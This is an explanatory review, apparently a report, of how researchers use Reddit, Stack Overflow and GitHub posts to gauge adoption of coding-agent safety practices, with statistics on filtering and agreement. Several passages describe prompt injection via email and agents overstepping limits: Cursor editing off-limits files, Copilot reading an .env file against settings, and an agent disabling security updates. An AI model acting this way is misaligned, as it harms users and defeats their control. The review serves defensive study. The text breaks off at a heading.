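# What practitioner forums reveal about real adoption of agent safety practices

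## What are agent safety practices, and why look for them in forums?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or use online services over several steps. An agent with access to the command line can delete a folder, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The Forum's working definition is "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user, which includes chat assistants that run code, programs that browse the web, and coding agents that work inside a software project.

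Agent safety practices are the habits and settings builders use to try to prevent or limit harm from an agent, whether from an error or an attacker. A builder is anyone who develops, configures or runs agents, including a programmer who installs a coding agent on a laptop and a team that sells one. Builders share problems and fixes on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and on GitHub, which hosts software projects and their bug reports. Some GitHub projects also contain configuration files that record how someone set up an agent. Repository mining is the systematic study of code, issues, discussions and other such records.

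### How many developers use agents

In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 31% of respondents said they used AI agents at work. *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 59% said so in a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Part of the increase may come from differences in who answered, since the share of people who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. That would be odd if the same population were simply taking up agents.

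The highest figures come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. JetBrains sells programming software, including coding agents, so it has an interest in the result, but it sets regional quotas and reweights the answers to match the world's developers. Stack Overflow's respondents are self-selected, and the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use in 2026, so the latest annual survey is a poor guide to the trend.

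That survey, which Stack Overflow published in October 2026 with 30,903 responses, is more useful for learning what people do with AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. Developers mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, though that is still a lot of people given the harm a mistake there can do.

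### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer working on a web shop tells a coding agent to fix a failing test that involves dates, then turns to something else.

If the agent runs under the developer's own account, it can typically reach whatever the developer can, including other projects on the disk and perhaps the company's cloud account. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, which here is one project folder and the program that runs the tests. Builders find this hard because nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will need, and broad access saves interruptions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

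The agent then reads the project, often starting with an instruction file. This is a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents working on the project, such as which command runs the tests and which folders to leave alone. A line in that file forbidding changes to the customer database prevents them only if the model follows it. A built-in control, by contrast, is a setting that makes the software itself block or allow an action, regardless of what the model outputs.

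The files an agent can read may include passwords or access keys in plain text. Once the agent has read a key, the key can end up in a log, in generated code or in a message to an outside service. Builders protect secrets by storing them outside the project, blocking the agent from reading them, or supplying test keys that give access to nothing valuable. The agent may also read text written by strangers, such as a bug report or a web page. That text can contain a prompt injection, which diverts the agent from its user's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the attack works when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

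Next the agent needs to run a command, so it stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) treat this as a typical moment in the work, with the developer approving or rejecting the action and the agent carrying on. The command might run the tests, but it might also clear out a database first because a clean database makes them pass. A prompt prevents that only if the developer reads and understands it, and earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern about users who click through prompts passively.

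A sandbox depends less on anyone's attention. It is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, so a bad command damages only a disposable copy of the project. The protection depends on those limits, and a sandbox with the real database password and an open internet connection still leaves the database exposed.

To fix the test, the agent installs a package, a bundle of code that someone else wrote and published. It may pick an outdated package or the wrong one. An attacker may have published a malicious package under a similar name, and installing it can immediately run the attacker's code. The permission prompt may show little more than the package's name, which gives the user little basis for a decision. It helps to check where the package comes from and to install it in a sandbox with no secrets and limited outbound network access.

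Builders face the same choice when they extend the agent itself. A skill is a shareable package of instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Both give the model text from a third party, and both can involve a third party's code, so a compromised tool can harm the user both by injecting instructions and by running malicious code. Vetting means finding out who made a skill or server, reading what it contains and checking what access it requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep directories of vetted tools, and builders can try any other tool in a sandbox before giving it access to real data.

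Finally, the agent edits files. It may fix the date code, but it may also change six other files or delete the test. Version control, a system that records every change to a project's files, lets the developer see the edits and undo them. Backups cover what version control usually leaves out, such as databases. Reviewing output means reading the changes before accepting them. Builders seem to value this, since 48% in the Stack Overflow survey said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Code can be checked this way, but the earlier steps can't, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code. To check those steps, the developer needs logging, a record of the commands the agent ran and the files and services it used.

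### Errors and attacks

An agent can cause harm on its own or because an attacker manipulates it. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent assigned to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which hidden instructions in an email lead the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender.

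Forum posts mix accidents and attacks, often because the poster cannot tell which occurred. When someone writes that an agent deleted a settings folder, the cause may have been a vague instruction, an ordinary model error, or planted text in a file. The distinction still matters for judging advice, since a practice that works well against one can be nearly useless against the other.

| Practice | Against the agent's own errors | Against an attacker |
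|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Stop a destructive command if the person reads the request | Weaker, since a planted command can look routine |
| Least privilege | Limits what a mistake can reach | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach |
| Sandbox | Confines damage to a disposable environment | Can also block the route by which data leaves |
| Protection of secrets | Prevents accidental leaks into code or logs | Leaves less to steal |
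| Version control and backups | Restore deleted or damaged files | Cannot call back stolen data |
| Review of output | Catches wrong or excessive edits | May catch planted code, misses what commands did |
| Logging | Shows which step went wrong | Helps to trace an intrusion after the fact |
| Vetting of skills and MCP servers | Weeds out badly made tools | Keeps out some malicious ones |

Logging is less effective against an intruder who works through an agent with legitimate access. The log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that this delays detection.

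Some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal private data, and the Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal never to allow all three at once. This rule deals almost entirely with attackers, so an agent that follows it can still wipe a disk by mistake.

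### What official guidance recommends

In the joint guidance of May 2026, six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In a short summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations should introduce agents in small steps, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

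In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more technical advice, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The news site digit.fyi quotes its warning "do not rely on prompting alone", which applies directly to instruction files. The NCSC distinguishes between deployments where people approve each action beforehand, those where people watch and can step in, and those that nobody reviews. It wants the choice to depend on how much harm an unexpected action could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists separate NCSC recommendations, including understanding third-party components and planning for incidents. In October, three US agencies followed with ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents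 (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

The agencies broadly agree with each other and with the practices in the table, but their advice fits some builders badly. The joint guidance is written for government, critical infrastructure and industry, where someone can assign responsibility for monitoring. A freelancer with a coding agent has no one else to assign it to. The work behind JetBrains' 90% is also probably not all low-risk and non-sensitive.

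### Five kinds of evidence

There are five easily confused kinds of evidence on whether builders follow any of these practices. Sandboxing can illustrate all five.

- Talk is what builders discuss. A long thread about sandboxes shows that the subject interests or annoys people.
- Advice is what they recommend. A reply that urges everyone to use a sandbox shows what its writer thinks is right, or would like to be seen recommending.
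- Self-report is what they say they do, usually in answer to a survey. It covers private habits, and it relies on memory and honesty.
- Configuration is what they have set up. A sandbox definition in a public project proves that somebody wrote one, and leaves open whether anyone runs the agent inside it.
- Observed behaviour is what records of actual use show, for instance that an agent's commands did run in a sandbox. It is the most direct evidence, and the companies that run the agents hold much of it.

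The gaps between these can be large. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Those figures are self-reported. Wu and colleagues cite a study of records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. The same users would look careless in a survey that asked only about approvals and vigilant in one that asked only about interruptions. None of the five is enough by itself to judge a whole field's safety culture, meaning the shared values, habits and expectations that determine how much weight a group gives to safety in practice.

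### Why forums help, and where they mislead

Forums are useful mainly because people post there without being asked. A survey can cover only what its designers thought to include, as good designers know. Before writing their questionnaire, Wu and colleagues ran three Google searches on developers and coding agents and read the first 20 results of each to learn which topics developers were already raising. Someone who has just lost a day's work to an agent will describe the failure in their own words, often with the command that caused it, and may bring up a problem that no researcher had thought to ask about.

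Forums also contain accounts of failures that firms do not publish. A company whose agent erased a test database has little to gain from announcing it, and US practices for reporting incidents are voluntary. An employee writing under a pseudonym has fewer reasons to keep quiet. The replies are useful too, because they show the advice builders give one another and any objections to it.

Even so, the amount of forum discussion doesn't measure adoption. People post when they have trouble, so a practice that works smoothly, such as running an agent in a sandbox, could spread widely and leave little trace. People may also discuss a precaution at length because it is awkward to use, then give up on it. Those who post may differ from those who only read, which would make forum posts a biased sample. Some discussion is also leaving the forums, since a builder can ask a chatbot how to silence permission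 prompts without posting anything. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey results, 70% of respondents said they ask AI for answers, and 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions.

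## How do researchers turn forum posts into evidence?

Reddit alone has far more posts about coding agents than a research team can read, so researchers collect posts in bulk, filter them with software, and read what remains. They lose posts at every step, which affects what the final count means. Three recent studies show how this works: one of Stack Overflow and GitHub, one of Reddit, and one of Reddit and GitHub together.

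### Choosing platforms

The platform researchers choose largely determines which people and problems they find. Stack Overflow questions usually concern one technical problem and carry tags, which are subject labels such as "python". GitHub issues are bug reports and requests that users send to a project's maintainers. Reddit threads are less structured and mix complaints, warnings and jokes with replies that often contain advice.

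In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 84% of developers named Stack Overflow as a community platform they had used or planned to use, 67% named GitHub and 61% named YouTube. Stack Overflow's lead is unsurprising among its own respondents. YouTube's third place is a problem for forum research because a study of written posts misses whatever builders learn from videos.

Researchers who study Reddit have to pick communities, called subreddits. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, listed AI code editors and coding agents from websites and blog posts, then searched for subreddits about each one. They added general programming communities, for a total of 46 subreddits, and downloaded 15.4 million posts and comments from January 2023 to March 2026.

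### Building a corpus from tags

On Stack Overflow, tags do some of the sorting. Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, started with the tag "agent", which returned 1,379 questions. That is too narrow, since someone who builds an agent with LangChain, a popular programming framework for language models, may use only the tag "langchain". They therefore used tag expansion. They collected the 1,047 other tags that appeared on those questions and calculated two ratios for each one:

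- relevance = agent questions with the tag ÷ all questions with the tag
- significance = agent questions with the tag ÷ all questions in the starting set

A hypothetical tag that appears on 200 questions, 50 of which also have the tag "agent", has a relevance of 50/200 = 0.25 and a significance of 50/1,379 = 0.036. A general tag such as "python" may have high significance because many agent questions carry it, but its relevance is tiny because most Python questions are unrelated to agents. A tag that appears only once, on an agent question, has a relevance of 1 but a significance of only 0.0007.

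A tag has to exceed a threshold on both the relevance and significance ratios. Asgari and colleagues tried relevance thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 and significance thresholds from 0.001 to 0.30, and read random posts to see at which thresholds the tags stopped being about agents. They don't report the pair they chose in their method section, and they added two of the final 15 tags by hand, so another team couldn't rebuild the list from the formulas alone.

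The team found 4,783 posts under the 15 tags. They removed 740 duplicates and 1,172 posts from before the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, which left 2,871 questions. They then added 530 accepted answers and removed 210 texts about other kinds of agent, such as simulated agents and the "build agents" that compile software, leaving 3,191 texts. The paper describes these as questions with accepted answers, but the total comes from counting questions and answers separately, and most of the questions had no accepted answer.

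The tags also limit whose problems the corpus contains. Most are names of programming frameworks, and none is the name of a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor. LangChain alone accounts for about 71% of the technology use the team found on Stack Overflow. The corpus therefore mostly covers people who program agents and offers little evidence about those who install one on a laptop. To broaden it, Asgari and colleagues added 64,098 issues from 18 GitHub projects chosen mainly by popularity. They dropped issues that were not in English.

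### Finding topics by machine

Topic modelling sorts a large collection of texts by the words that tend to occur together. The usual method is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. It treats a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a post as a mixture of topics. The probability of a word appearing in a post is then

P(word in post) = sum over all topics of P(word in topic) × P(topic in post)

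The program's only input is the words in the posts. It searches for a set of topics, and a mix of those topics for each post, that would make those words likely. A person then names each topic after reading its most probable words and some of the posts. For example, "install", "version" and "import" might be the top words in a topic about installation problems.

The researcher must set the number of topics, K, in advance. Asgari and colleagues tried every value from 5 to 20, three times each, and compared coherence, a score for how well a topic's leading words belong together. Seven topics scored highest, at 0.462, but five, six and eight did about as well. The first two authors chose among them by reading the top 20 posts in each topic. They took two other settings from earlier research: α = 50/K, which influences how evenly a post spreads across topics, and β = 0.01, which influences how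 evenly a topic spreads across words.

LDA works reasonably well for finding the main subjects of a large forum but poorly for finding rare ones. If 1% of the texts in this corpus were about permissions, that would be about 32 texts, while the smallest of the seven topics has 309. LDA would probably scatter those 32 among topics about installation or tool use. The lack of a safety topic in an LDA study is therefore weak evidence that nobody asked about safety.

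Cleaning the text before analysis loses more information. Asgari and colleagues removed code blocks, as most such studies do, but a code block may be the only part of a post that shows the poster had switched off permission prompts. They also removed stop words, which are very common words that add little to a topic. Standard lists include "not", so "I did not use a sandbox" and "I did use a sandbox" can look the same to the program.

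The team checked the results by hand on 343 of the 3,191 texts, the standard sample size for estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. However, they were more likely to select texts that the model had assigned to a topic with higher confidence. A question that is mostly about installation and briefly mentions a leaked password would be less likely to be checked.

### Reading and coding by hand

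In open coding, researchers read each post and give it a short label that stays close to what it describes, without choosing from a fixed list. One label in Akhond and colleagues' study is "Read API keys from .env file" (many projects keep passwords and access keys in an .env file). In the next step, axial coding, researchers group related labels into broader categories. Akhond and colleagues began with a pilot set of 50 posts to agree on rules. They had chosen the two top categories, security and privacy, beforehand with the help of international standards, so the process was not entirely open.

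The labeling rules affect the counts. One poster wrote that Cursor, an AI code editor, had bypassed a list of off-limits files and changed some of them. That post received two labels, one for the change and one for breaking the user's rule. A post about files that silently disappeared received one. Of the 446 posts in the final set, 81 fell into more than one category, so the category percentages don't have to add up to 100. They are also percentages of posts rather than incidents, and several people can post about the same incident.

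Open coding can find a rare or unexpected problem that LDA would obscure. Its main weakness is that coders depend on the poster's account, which may leave out what caused the failure. Akhond and colleagues therefore call their results "developer-reported issues", though they tried to reproduce some of them. In one test, GitHub Copilot read and tried to change an .env file despite settings that should have prevented it. Such tests are strong evidence, but they take time, and a later version of the tool may behave differently.

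Researchers now also use language models for part of the coding. Akhond and colleagues used GPT-OSS:20B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, to extract 2,737 candidate suggestions from 6,280 comments. They merged these into 13 categories, had the model label every comment again, and reviewed all the labels themselves. That left 1,318 comments with usable advice. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but people may agree more easily when they check existing labels than when they assign their own.

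### One filter, worked through

Akhond and colleagues drew the 446 posts from a corpus of 1.1 million, taken from the 29 subreddits that turned out to have relevant material. They used 20 example posts to help write a prompt for GPT-OSS:20B and designed it to include doubtful cases. The model flagged 3,801 posts as possibly about security or privacy. Two authors then read the title and body of each flagged post and kept 446, or about one in every 2,500 posts in the corpus.

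To check the filter, the authors took 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had rejected, and judged them by hand. Of the flagged posts, 21 were relevant (true positives) and 79 were not (false positives). None of the rejected posts was relevant, so there were no misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant posts that the filter flags:

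- precision = 21 / (21 + 79) = 0.21
- recall = 21 / (21 + 0) = 1.00

The low precision did little harm, because people read every flagged post anyway. The audit sample may have been unusual, though. The authors kept 446 of all 3,801 flagged posts, or 11.7%, and at that rate a random sample of 100 would contain 21 or more relevant posts less than 1% of the time. The audit used only posts from November 2025 to March 2026, to avoid the months that had supplied the prompt's examples. The filter may have worked better on those later posts, or the authors may have judged more generously in the audit.

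The next check concerns the two human readers, who worked independently on the 3,801 flagged posts.

| | Second author: relevant | Second author: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| First author: relevant | 431 | 15 |
| First author: not relevant | 11 | 3,344 |

They agreed on 3,775 posts, or 99.3%. That sounds better than it is, because most of the posts were irrelevant, and two people who nearly always answer "not relevant" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement to expect by chance, p(e):

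κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

The first author marked 446 posts as relevant (11.73%) and the second marked 442 (11.63%). At those rates, both would say "relevant" by chance for 0.1173 × 0.1163 = 1.4% of posts and "not relevant" for 0.8827 × 0.8837 = 78.0%, so the agreement expected by chance, p(e), is 0.7937. They actually agreed on 99.32% of posts, so kappa is (0.9932 − 0.7937) / (1 − 0.7937) = 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

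This very high value shows that the two applied their shared rules consistently, though they could still have made the same mistakes. The authors settled the 26 disputes by discussion, keeping 15 posts and dropping 11.

### Did the filter really find everything?

The perfect recall is the weakest number in the audit. Akhond and colleagues found no misses among 100 rejected posts. Because that sample was small, they checked 200 more, again found none, and concluded that the remaining risk was low. The miss rate is low, but the filter rejected almost 1.1 million posts, so it could still have missed many relevant ones.

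If a share p of the rejected posts were relevant, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. So if a sample of 300 contains no relevant posts, p could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. One percent of the rejected posts is about 11,000. In that worst case, the 446 posts would be about 4% of the relevant ones.

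The real number of misses is probably much lower than the worst case, since the authors designed the prompt to let doubtful posts through. But the audit is consistent with any recall from 4% to 100%, because it drew equal samples from two piles, one almost 300 times as large as the other. The authors would have had to read about 7,400 rejected posts without finding a miss to show with the same confidence that the filter found at least half of the relevant posts, and about 66,000 to show that it found at least 90%.

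Reading all 66,000 posts rejected as irrelevant would take too long, so researchers can search them for phrases such as "deleted my" or "API key", or run a different model over them, and read only the hits. This finds some wrongly rejected posts, but mainly ones that resemble what the researchers already have in mind.

A common type of problem would probably appear among 446 posts even if the filter had missed many others, so the list of problems is fairly reliable. Counts and percentages are less reliable, especially if the missed posts differ from the ones the filter caught. For example, a builder who asks how to stop an agent from constantly requesting approval may see this as a question about convenience, and a filter for security discussions could easily miss it. That post would be one of the most useful for a study of which precautions people skip.

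Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) later used the same design on a smaller scale in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* a study of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that people run on their own machines. They kept only the posts that two models both flagged, which cut about 25,000 posts to 1,218. After reading these, they kept 162. Precision in the audits was between 4% and 8%, and again there were no misses.

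Requiring both models to agree saves reading, but it loses any post that either model overlooks. Keeping every post that at least one model flagged would have missed fewer relevant posts but required more reading. The extra check of 200 rejected posts covered only those that both models had rejected, so it left out the disputed posts, where misses seem most likely. If the checks are pooled even with this gap, none of the 300 posts checked was relevant. That result allows for up to about 240 missed posts, in which case the filter would have found at least 40% of the relevant ones. This minimum is far higher than the first study's simply because the corpus is smaller.

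### The decline of Stack Overflow

Even a perfect filter can only find what people have posted. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), Stack Overflow received 969 new questions on all subjects in September 2026, 99.5% below the peak.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
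| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of monthly questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT came out, and many commenters blame the site's harsh treatment of beginners for that part of the fall. The recent monthly figures are also unstable. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reports 1,304, and KIberblick's later query returned 1,175. PPC Land explains that the public database omits deleted questions, so a month's count normally shrinks somewhat over time. But deletion can't explain why the June figure rose from 1,076 in PPC Land's count to 1,705 in KIberblick's. The long decline is beyond doubt, but a difference between two recent months is weak evidence of a real change.

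The remaining questions are also different. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI model to grade their difficulty and found that basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years later. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar shift in an analysis of 9.3 million questions. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

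*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) suggests that Stack Overflow may become more valuable to researchers because the remaining questions are longer and richer. That may be true for research on hard programming problems, but it seems wrong for research on precautions, since a builder who has never heard of a sandbox is unlikely to ask an advanced question about one.

It is less clear which users are leaving. The same paper cites research that found the decline mainly among newer users. But a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right if beginners have stopped asking questions and experts have stopped answering them. Researchers would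 then have fewer questions to study, and fewer people would be correcting bad advice.

Most of the newer work on agents has moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit and GitHub. This makes trends hard to follow, because a difference between Stack Overflow posts from 2022 and Reddit posts from 2026 may come only from the change of platform.

### People who never post

Most forum readers rarely or never participate. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month, but 31% had never asked, answered, commented or voted there, and another 38% did so less than once a year (Stack Overflow, 2025). The true share of these quiet users is probably higher, because Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels.

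Employees of large firms may be especially hard to find on forums, because such firms often have security teams to ask and rules against describing internal systems in public. About 30% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey worked in organisations with at least 1,000 people. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may not represent such employees. The direction of the error is uncertain, because large firms may have stricter controls than hobbyists but may also give agents access to more valuable systems. Surveys and interviews can reach some of these employees, but they rely on self-report.

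Forum posts also leave out private conversation. Stack Overflow reports that 72% of developers in the 2026 survey turned to people they work with when they needed a specific answer. The company now sells Stack Internal, a private knowledge store for firms, which its head of community describes in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Many makers and users of agents also talk on chat servers such as Discord, which ordinary web searches don't cover. How much safety advice passes through these channels is unknown. A researcher could join a server and ask permission to study it, but members may then write differently, and publishing the messages for others to check would raise privacy problems.

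### Posts that vanish, and posts that mislead

Some posts disappear before researchers can collect them. A builder who has accidentally published an access key has a good reason to delete the post, so deletion may remove some of the clearest evidence of carelessness. Moderation removes or buries other posts. PPC Land cites a finding that 49% of 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. Akhond and colleagues published all the Reddit data they had collected so that later changes on the site can't affect attempts to repeat their work. Such an archive can't recover posts deleted before the download, and it keeps posts that their authors may later want to withdraw.

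Some forum posts come from bots and marketers. The developer Pieter Levels has remarked that promotional bots have taken over Reddit, according to Huxiu. That is one person's impression, and there seems to be no good measurement of bot activity in the subreddits these studies use. But a firm that sells sandboxes has a clear motive to post, since it gains from frightening stories about agents running without one. Researchers can exclude new accounts, repeated texts and posts that link to products. These filters catch crude advertising, but they also remove real beginners who open an account to report a disaster, and they may miss a well-written bot post. Stack Overflow has also launched a test version of a site where agents share knowledge, so some future posts will come openly from machines.

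News about an incident can also inflate the number of reports. Akhond and colleagues found that reports peaked in mid-2025, then fell and stayed fairly steady. They don't trace the peak to a particular event, but their corpus includes a post relaying the news that someone had slipped a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, rather than describing a personal loss. Researchers can count incidents separately from posts, or repeat the analysis without the busiest months. Neither is easy when posts omit dates and versions, and the busiest months may also have the most real failures.

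Popular tools attract more complaints because more people use them. In Akhond and colleagues' study, Cursor had the most problem posts, at 130, while Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, had 16. Reddit had about 24,000 posts on Cursor and 22,000 on Visual Studio Code, so the rates are about 5.4 and 0.7 problem posts per thousand. Adjusting for total posts therefore barely changes the gap. But much of the AI in Visual Studio Code comes from add-ons with their own names, so users may blame the add-on rather than the editor. A fair comparison would need vendors' records of how many people used each tool and what they let it do.

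Combining sources helps with some of these problems. In the OpenClaw study, Akhond and colleagues paired Reddit posts with GitHub issues, which usually contain more technical detail and show how maintainers responded. Of the 358 issues they found with a security label, only 180 described a concrete security concern. Counting labels would therefore have nearly doubled the number of problems, while still missing any that nobody had labelled. Agreement between the two sources makes a problem more credible, but both include only what people chose to report in public.

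## How much do agent builders talk about safety?

Safety makes up a small part of what builders write in public about agents. In the main studies, the share ranges from 0.04% to about 9%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and where they looked.

### What developers ask on Stack Overflow

Asgari and colleagues sorted 3,191 Stack Overflow posts about agents, written between June 2021 and 2025, into seven topics. None of them is security.

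| Topic | Share of the 3,191 posts |
|---|---|
| Installation and conflicts between software packages | 20.9% |
| Storing documents so that an agent can search them | 17.3% |
| Writing prompts and controlling the format of output | 17.0% |
| Orchestration (coordinating an agent's steps and tools) | 13.0% |
| Operations (running agents as a service) | 12.2% |
| Building chatbots that look up documents before answering | 9.8% |
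| Robustness, reliability and evaluation | 9.7% |

The 343 posts that the team read by hand are better evidence, because a topic model easily misses a rare subject. An early version of the paper divides them into 77 narrow categories, one of which is "Security/Compliance Controls". That category contains one of the 33 posts the team read on robustness (3.03%).

Some posts about precautions are probably filed under other labels. The operations topic includes handling access keys, and the largest category under robustness, with seven posts, includes permission problems. If a builder asks why an agent can't write to a folder, the question would probably be classed as a technical fault, whether the builder restricted the agent on purpose or wants to give it more access.

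The current version of the paper uses 28 broader categories, and one of them, "Execution Policies & Human Control", sounds much closer to safety. It makes up 31.71% of the hand-read posts in its topic, or about 13 of the 343 posts (4%). But "policies" can refer to ordinary engineering. In the early version, the largest category under orchestration was "Tool-Use Coordination Policies", with ten posts on matters such as stopping an agent from using two conflicting tools at once. Posts about pausing an agent for a person's input were in a separate category near the bottom of the list. If the 13 posts are a similar mix, only a few concern human approval. Even those may be about product design, such as having a travel-booking agent ask the customer to confirm.

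### What they report on GitHub

The 64,098 GitHub issues in the same study fall into 13 topics, and again none is about security. The closest is "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", which covers 8.91% of the issues, or about 5,700. Of these, 44.9% were still open when the team collected them. The next highest rate for any topic was 17.4%.

This topic is weak evidence that thousands of builders are fighting with safety rules. Asgari and colleagues mention guardrails when they describe how the topic has grown since mid-2024, but they mention them together with schemas, which are required formats for data. Their recommendations also group the topic with tool-calling formats and validation rules. An agent that sends a calendar tool a date in the wrong format breaks a rule of this kind. The people who report such failures are probably annoyed, but we can't infer much from that about how builders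 feel about permission prompts or sandboxes.

RAGFlow's backlog could account for most of the unresolved issues in the topic, and so for its high open rate. Several thousand of the issues come from projects for searching documents, chiefly RAGFlow, which had 3,004 open issues out of 6,186, and LlamaIndex, which had 270 out of 6,833. The words "policy" and "template" may also come from the standard text in bug-report forms, which can include rules about how to fill them in. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in another project, where two of the 25 largest topics consisted largely of text from bots that sort incoming issues. Someone would have to read a few hundred of the 5,700 issues to check these explanations. Until then, the topic is poor evidence of either concern for safety or resentment of it.

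Rumriankit and colleagues searched the Visual Studio Code issue tracker for 12 terms, such as "Copilot" and "Claude", and found 43,806 issues from January 2021 to 9 June 2026. They used a classifier to remove issues that mentioned AI only in passing, which left 25,227. The data are mostly recent. The yearly count of keyword matches rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, as Microsoft built agents into the editor.

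Their figure for security is 8.9%, the highest share in any of these studies. That is about 15 of the 169 issues checked by hand. Even if the 169 were a perfectly random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. One person assigned all the labels with help from an AI tool, and when that person relabelled 300 issues, only 81% of the new labels matched the originals.

The meaning of "security" is a bigger problem than the sample size. Only one of the 25 largest topics has that label, and its 492 issues are about signing in to AI services. A developer who can't log in to Copilot has a security problem, but not one about what an agent might delete or leak. Issues about automatic approval and sandboxing appear only in smaller topics. MCP server setup is a large topic, with 641 issues, but it is classified under productivity. Some of those issues may involve decisions about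 access, but we can't tell from the label.

### What they discuss in agent projects

GitHub also has discussion pages, where users ask questions and share ideas. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, collected 8,710 discussions from 1,575 agent projects that were created or updated between 2022 and July 2025. They sorted the difficulties they found into four groups: faulty logic, tools, performance and version conflicts. They put permission errors under tools, along with usage limits and missing software libraries.

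Wang and colleagues also used a separate, larger set of 11,910 discussions about ten agent frameworks, about half of them on LangChain. They used this set only to compare the frameworks on five qualities, such as how hard they are to learn and maintain. Security was not one of the five, so the comparison can't show whether developers cared about it, even if they mentioned it often.

The method is also likely to miss side remarks, because GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reduced each of the 8,710 discussions to one sentence about its core issue. If someone asked for help with an installation and added that they were worried about their passwords, the summary would probably mention only the installation.

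The percentages are also less trustworthy than the broad categories, because they change within the paper. Tool problems make up 14% of the total in the introduction and 25.61% in a summary of the results, while performance problems go from 25% to 16.03%.

One of those categories, problems with ending a task, does concern harm from an agent's own errors. It accounts for more than 21% of the failures, and in about 8% of cases an agent keeps calling tools or other agents until the system cuts it off. Such an agent can run up a large bill or repeat a harmful action, so a limit on the number of steps is a safety practice. Wang and colleagues treat these cases as failures of logic, but researchers who began with a list of safety practices might have counted the same posts as safety talk.

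### One product on three sites

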